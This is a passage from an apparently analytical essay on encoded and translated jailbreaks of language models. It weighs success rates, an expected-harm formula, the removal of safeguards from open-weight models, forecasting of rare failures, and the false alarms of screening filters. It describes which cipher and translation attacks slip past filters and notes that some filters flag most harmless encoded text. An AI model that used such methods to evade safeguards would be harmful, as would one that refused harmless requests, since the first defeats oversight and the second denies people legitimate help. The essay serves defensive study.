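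Multiple-choice tests may also make the losses look smaller than they would be in a real attack. Random guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, so on the biology test where Haiku 4.5 normally scored 82.2%, a model that only guessed would still keep about 30% of that score. In many of the runs, the researchers also sent the answer choices in plain text, which could help a model that had only partly decoded the question. The questions were harmless stand-ins, and all the models came from one company.

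Longer tasks appear to be harder. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training acted as a research agent on biology tasks. Nine of the jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, and Morse code reduced it by 61%. Five of the nine used ciphers, and the agent often switched back to plain text when told to work in them, so the result doesn't show how well it could work entirely in cipher. The result still supports the earlier point that encoding is poorly suited to long projects.

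Even a small loss of accuracy matters when a task has many steps and the attacker can't recognise a mistake. Suppose a task needs ten correct answers in a row, and the jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right by the same proportion. With a 7.7% loss per answer, the chance of getting all ten right is 45% of what it would be without a jailbreak. With a 33.1% loss, it is about 2%. An expert who can spot a wrong answer would ask again. The loss therefore protects best against novices, whom Sharma and colleagues most want to keep from getting expert help.

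Rewording a question can also change its meaning, which makes the answer less useful to the attacker. Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of prompts from the bug bounty to a model with no safety training. It gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. The sample presumably included failed experiments, so the figure overstates how often a good rewording fails to get a detailed answer. Still, an attacker who needs an exact answer has a reason to prefer a cipher, which grows stronger as models get better at decoding. This is a better argument for expecting more ciphers in future than the 19 of 28, but it depends on attackers finding a cipher that the filters miss.

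### Models without safeguards

Determined attackers may not need a cipher. They can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and remove its safeguards with further training. One of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos recovered moved to a model without safeguards.

Removing a model's safeguards seems to do little damage to the model. Nikolić and colleagues undid the refusals in two Llama 3.1 models with further training, and the models kept most of their accuracy. However, the researchers had added those refusals themselves. Undoing a developer's own safety training could be harder or do more damage.

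A cipher is then useful to an attacker only if the jailbroken model performs better than the open one. On the five tests above, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 averaged 40.8%. An open model as capable as Haiku 4.5 would score about 61%, so nobody with access to it would gain from jailbreaking Haiku. But jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged 76.5% at maximum thinking, well above that open model and only slightly below plain Opus 4.5. Someone who needed the extra accuracy would still have a reason to attack Opus, if they could get past its safeguards.

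The reply is therefore strong for tasks that an ordinary model can do, such as writing a fraudulent email. It is much weaker for tasks that only the best models can do, including the dangerous technical work that most concerns supporters of the worst-case view. Even for those tasks, a jailbreak is an advantage only until an open model can do them equally well.

Open models also make the adaptation argument harder to test. If a company tightened its safeguards and saw no increase in cipher use, it could not tell from its own logs whether the blocked users had given up or were getting the same help from an open model.

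## What failure on a constructed input predicts

When a model answers a harmful request in Base64, the failure can support two different conclusions. The first is that attackers will use Base64 to hurt people, which depends on how many attackers use it, how often it works, and what they do with the answers. The second is that the model's safety training has gaps, so the model will also fail on unfamiliar inputs that people really send. The second conclusion could be true even if no attacker ever used Base64.

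### From a success rate to expected harm

The expected harm from one method of attack over a given period is the product of six numbers:

*H* = *N* × *a* × *m* × *s* × *u* × *v*

*N* is the number of prompts, *a* is the share of prompts that are attacks, and *m* is the share of attacks that use the method. A share *s* of the attacks that use the method get a harmful answer, and a share *u* of those answers are good enough to use. The last factor, *v*, is the average harm from a usable answer, beyond what the attacker could have done with a search engine or an open model. Papers on jailbreaks mostly report *s*. Searches of chat logs and abuse reports give information about *a* and *m*, and measurements of the jailbreak tax help estimate *u*.

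Suppose that a service receives 100 encoded attacks and 300,000 role-play attacks a day (all figures here are invented). Half of the encoded attacks succeed and 60% of the resulting answers are usable, so encodings produce 30 usable answers. Only 1% of the role-play attacks produce a usable answer, but that is 3,000 answers. An encoded attack is therefore 30 times as likely to produce a usable answer, but encodings produce only a hundredth as many usable answers in total. The two methods do equal harm only if the answers obtained by encoding are, on average, 100 times as harmful.

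A factor of 100 is conceivable, because many people use role play to get erotic stories, whereas someone who bothers to devise a cipher may want something much worse. But there is little evidence about what cipher users want. In the bug bounties and contests where ciphers were common, the organisers chose the forbidden questions.

In the same example, blocking every encoded attack would prevent at most 30 usable answers a day, and fewer if some of the blocked attackers found another way to get an answer. Lowering the success rate of role-play attacks from 1% to 0.99% would also prevent 30.

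The uncertainty about *m* and *s* is large enough to reverse these results. None of the 200 jailbreaks that Jiang and colleagues read by hand used a cipher or an encoding, but the true share could still be 1.5%. At that share, the service would receive 15,000 encoded attacks a day and give 4,500 usable answers, more than for role play. On the other hand, fixed obfuscation worked on Opus 4.8 in only 0.17% of attempts. At that success rate, the original 100 encoded attacks would produce about one usable answer every ten days.

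### Success rates that depend on the judge

Even *s* depends on how replies are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, isiZulu and Guarani and kept the best of the four replies. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing, the attack succeeded in four cases (2.7%). Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the refusal-phrase test and the least successful by the stricter one.

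Most of the apparent successes against Vicuna were misunderstandings. In 31 of its 50 final replies, it only translated the request back into English. The models tested are small and two are old, so a current commercial model would probably understand isiZulu far better. The researchers also had not checked the stricter judge against human readers. But the gap is so wide that a success rate based on refusal phrases can't be used to estimate harm unless someone also measures *u*.

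The number of attempts also matters. The same researchers sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2, one of the models, 100 times in plain English. Half of the requests eventually drew a reply that the stricter judge counted as harmful. The best of the eight attacks had succeeded on 30% of the requests with that model, and translation on 2%. The comparison is uneven because the attacks had far fewer attempts, and some of the replies to the plain requests were incoherent. Still, an attacker who can easily repeat a plain request many times may not need a cipher.

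### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Repetition is also a problem for developers, because a reply that is too rare to appear in testing may appear regularly once a model handles billions of prompts a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. Instead of recording whether a prompt produced a harmful reply, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it would do so on any one attempt. If prompt *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one harmful reply to *n* prompts is

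1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 63%. In practice, a few prompts usually have much higher probabilities than the rest and account for most of the risk.

The forecast depends on how these highest probabilities grow. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law, shrinking by the same proportion whenever *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴, so −log *Q*(*n*) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (about one in 470) and one in 100,000 will exceed 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (about one in 60). Even if a test of 1,000 prompts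 had produced nothing harmful, a developer could therefore predict from it that a service receiving 100,000 prompts would receive one that worked about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and compared the forecast with the result for a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They never tested an increase of more than a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of prompts would depend on the trend continuing.

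The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution, and rare encodings can easily break this assumption. If one real prompt in 10,000 is a Base64 attack that works half the time, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such attacks. The trend would then reflect only the plain prompts, and the forecast could be far too low. If the developer tested only Base64 attacks, the forecast would describe the most effective Base64 attack in a larger collection, but not how many people would send one.

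Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers may adapt, but also that a search for the most damaging prompt can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small public trial. For encodings, a company would need a sample large enough to include some encoded attacks, which is the same problem as measuring *m*.

### Altered pictures and new pictures

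The best evidence on whether constructed tests reveal a wider weakness comes from image recognition. When Taori and colleagues compared altered pictures with unaltered ones from new sources, they first had to separate robustness from ordinary skill, because a model that is better at recognising familiar pictures is usually better at unfamiliar ones too. They defined a model's effective robustness as

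ρ = *acc*₂ − β(*acc*₁)

where *acc*₁ is its accuracy on the familiar test and *acc*₂ its accuracy on the unfamiliar one. The function β gives the accuracy on the unfamiliar test that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same *acc*₁. If ordinary models that score 90% on familiar pictures usually score 78% on new ones, a model that scores 90% and 80% has an effective robustness of two points. (These three percentages are invented.)

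They then compared effective robustness on altered pictures with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the original test. The correlation was 0.24 for common alterations such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for adversarial alterations, which a program designs to mislead the model. Robustness to blur and noise therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness to the new photographs (the square of the correlation), and robustness to adversarial alterations accounted for almost none.

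Some predictors did better than these averages. Robustness to changes in brightness, for instance, predicted more than most, and models that resisted adversarial alterations also tended to give steadier answers across neighbouring frames of a video. But no single alteration predicted robustness to all the natural changes, and training a model on altered brightness did not make it much more robust to new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied sets of pictures helped with several natural changes, though not always.

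A constructed test can still be useful if researchers choose it by checking it against natural data. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting alterations, and those it selected predicted natural robustness better than existing tests did. Researchers could do the same for language models by trying many encodings, translations and rewordings, and keeping those on which failure correlates with failure on real prompts.

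The analogy with ciphers is loose in some respects. An image classifier of that period had to label a blurred picture directly, while a language model can sometimes decode a message and then judge the plain text. Machine-translated isiZulu is also closer to what a Zulu speaker writes than artificial noise is to a new photograph, so translation tests might predict more than pixel tests do. However, there is some evidence from text. Taori and colleagues report that Belinkov and Bisk, who studied single-word replacements, also found that robustness carried over only to a limited extent between artificial and natural changes.

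Whatever the correlation, the results are not a reason to stop testing for attacks that people actually use. Taori and colleagues warn against citing their study as a reason to abandon research on adversarial alterations, which they call a genuine security problem. Similarly, a cipher that skilled attackers use against a strong defence is worth blocking even if a model's failure on it doesn't predict how the model responds to Zulu speakers.

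### Whether safety training carries over

If safety training in plain English carries over to other forms of text, mismatched generalization should be less of a problem in newer models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that might have this effect. OpenAI trains the model on reasoning that refers to the text of the company's safety policies, then rewards it for using that reasoning well, so the model doesn't have to infer the rules from examples. The model works through the relevant policy before it answers.

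The announcement illustrates this with a request in ROT13, a Caesar shift of 13 places, for ways to avoid being traced by the police. The user tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to get round the policy, and refuses. Once it has written the request out in English, it no longer has to apply its training to an unfamiliar format. A capable model that reasons first could therefore be safer on ciphers than a weaker one, which is the opposite of what Wei and colleagues feared.

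The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. OpenAI reports that the method generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety problems and that o1 did well on a public set of jailbreaks. In the announcement, OpenAI gives no separate figures for encoded or translated requests and doesn't say whether the training data included any. If it did, o1 may have refused because it was trained on similar requests. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one without any encoded or translated requests in its safety data, and comparing how they respond to such requests.

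The earlier results for translated requests are ambiguous for the same reason. GPT-4o was nearly as safe in Swahili as in English when people asked plainly, but OpenAI may have trained it in Swahili. When researchers added a jailbreak, the gap between the two languages reappeared, so any carry-over of safety from English was too weak to withstand translation and a jailbreak together.

Carry-over can also fail when the task changes instead of the writing. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. Between pretraining and the later stages, the researchers trained it on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. Both kinds of document improved its behaviour in chat tests by a similar amount, but neither made a detectable difference in tests where the model acted as an agent. The experiment did not involve ciphers,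 but it suggests that a safety gain in chat may not appear in every setting.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) question whether failure to generalise is the right explanation. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models. A jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented harmless prompts in similar ways internally. They then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless prompts. This made the models more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the original.

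Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just a gap in safety training. The two explanations are hard to separate, because models that represent text similarly may also have similar gaps. The study pools results from its 33 jailbreak methods, so it doesn't show whether encodings behave like the rest. It also tests whether one prompt works on several models. Learning whether a model's failure on Base64 reveals a wider weakness would require testing whether other kinds of prompt also work on that model.

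### Comparing encoded attacks with attacks that people shared

No published study appears to have measured whether models that resist encoded attacks also resist the attacks people actually send. The nearest data come from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested systems that screen prompts for other models. It ran the jailbreak tests on 19 of these systems: five dedicated detectors and 14 general language models instructed to label each prompt as harmful or not.

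The researchers disguised 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with methods including encodings (Base64, ROT13, Morse code, Braille and digits in place of letters), low-resource languages, and role play or similar pretences. They also tested the systems on 1,364 of the shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. Those jailbreaks are real, but they are not a sample of traffic.

Some systems did well on one kind of attack and badly on the other. Two small detectors from Meta caught 93.1% and 89.3% of the shared jailbreaks but none of the encoded ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the opposite profile, catching 99.5% of the encoded attacks and 62.0% of the shared ones. (The researchers left out replies that gave no clear verdict, which were 15% of Sonnet 4.5's replies to the shared jailbreaks.)

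Waibl and colleagues do not report a correlation, but their published scores are enough to calculate one. For the 14 general models, detection of three kinds of constructed attack correlates with detection of the shared jailbreaks as follows:

| Constructed attack | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 0.23 | −0.34 to 0.68 |
| Low-resource languages | 0.54 | 0.01 to 0.83 |
| Role play and similar pretences | 0.71 | 0.28 to 0.90 |

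Failure on pretences predicts failure on the shared jailbreaks best, and failure on encodings predicts it least. This makes sense because most of the shared jailbreaks are themselves pretences. If the pattern is real, a test predicts real failures best when it resembles what people do, so a Base64 test is a poor way to predict whether a model will fail on a role play.

With only 14 models, though, the intervals overlap widely, and they are probably too narrow because the models come from only five developers. The correlations are also sensitive to which systems are included. Adding the five dedicated detectors changes the correlation for encodings from 0.23 to −0.23. Leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5 lowers the correlation for low-resource languages from 0.54 to 0.39. Some of the correlation may reflect general strictness, since a model that labels more of everything as harmful will catch more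 attacks of every kind. Effective robustness is meant to solve the same problem in image recognition.

The test also measures whether a model recognises an attack, not whether it would refuse to answer. A model might label a role play as harmless and still decline the request inside it. None of the shared jailbreaks can show how a model treats an isiZulu speaker's own question, which matters most for the uneven-exposure view.

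Doing well on one constructed attack does not guarantee doing well on another. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of the encoded requests but only 11.6% of those drawn as ASCII art, in which patterns of keyboard characters form large letters. The median for ASCII art across all 19 systems was also 11.6%. Screening models may miss these attacks because they can't read the letters. A miss can do harm only if the model behind the screen can read them, and in that case protection against Base64 has done little to close the wider gap between what the two models can read.

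### Deciding which inputs are realistic

Researchers could avoid some of this uncertainty by testing only realistic inputs, but they would need to define "realistic". One approach is to measure how likely the text is. In 2024, Boreiko and colleagues proposed a threat model based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words or word fragments. The model includes an attack only if the attack's n-grams occur often enough in a large body of ordinary text.

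A standard score for this is perplexity. For a text of *L* fragments *w*₁, *w*₂, … and runs of two, it is

exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *wᵢ*₋₁))

where *p*(*wᵢ* | *wᵢ*₋₁) is the share of times that fragment *wᵢ* follows the one before it. If every fragment in an English sentence has a one-in-100 chance of following its predecessor, the sentence has a perplexity of 100. If the chance is one in 10,000 for every fragment in a Base64 string, the string has a perplexity of 10,000. A limit of 1,000 would admit the sentence and exclude the string. (The chances and the limit are invented.)

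Such a limit seems reasonable for attacks that a program finds by trial and error. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks, a program added 20 fragments of near-gibberish to a request and improved them over 250 steps, with 512 candidates at each step, or up to 128,000 in total. The attack also requires access to the model's internal workings, and few fraudsters would go to that trouble.

Base64 also looks like gibberish, but it takes almost no effort to produce. The probability of a text is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it takes to write, and may also be a poor guide to who writes it. A program whose counts come mostly from English text will give an ordinary isiZulu sentence a very high perplexity. A role play in fluent English would easily pass a perplexity filter, even though it could take an attacker days to devise.

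Perplexity is a better measure of what a simple filter can block than of what people will send. To predict what people will send, researchers would do better to estimate the time and money an attacker needs to get a usable answer, including failed attempts, and to check the estimate against records of what attackers do. Waibl and colleagues come closer to this by leaving out attacks that a program has to optimise against a particular model and keeping those that anyone can apply to any request, such as Base64 and translation.

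### The cost of refusing innocent encoded text

A developer could respond to a failed Base64 test by having the model or its filter reject everything in Base64. This would produce an excellent test result, because most jailbreak tests contain only harmful requests. The 100 harmless requests in each part of the *BELLS-O* test show what such a result can conceal:

| Model | Encoded attacks caught | Harmless encoded requests flagged |
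|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 81.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94.4% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 77.7% | 66.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly every encoded attack by flagging almost all encoded text. GPT-5.2 caught slightly fewer attacks but flagged none of the harmless requests, so it must usually have understood the text. All the models in the table were acting as filters with only a brief instruction, so the figures don't show how often they would refuse a user's encoded question.

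The difference would matter a lot in ordinary traffic. The invented example used earlier for public chat logs had 900 harmless conversations with Base64 and ten attacks. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 827 of the harmless conversations and all ten attacks, while GPT-5.2 would flag nine of the attacks. GPT-5.2 flagged none of 100 harmless requests, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, or at most 27 of the 900 harmless conversations.

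Whether those false alarms are justified depends on the harm prevented. If, as before, half of the encoded attacks would have succeeded and 60% of the answers would have been usable, Sonnet 4.5 would prevent about three usable answers while raising 827 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a usable answer does about 280 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked conversation. For GPT-5.2, the factor is at most about ten. Preventing help with a biological weapon would easily justify the false alarms from either model, but preventing help with a spam email might not. The calculation is rough because the harmless requests in the test were disguised everyday questions, not the images, keys and error messages that programmers paste into a chat.

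A developer who reports how often a model resists encoded attacks should therefore also report how often it rejects harmless encoded text. The same applies to low-resource languages, where false alarms affect people who haven't disguised anything. Most of the general models flagged none of the harmless requests in those languages, but Ministral 3B flagged 20.2% of them, and LLM Guard, one of the dedicated detectors, flagged 36.4%.
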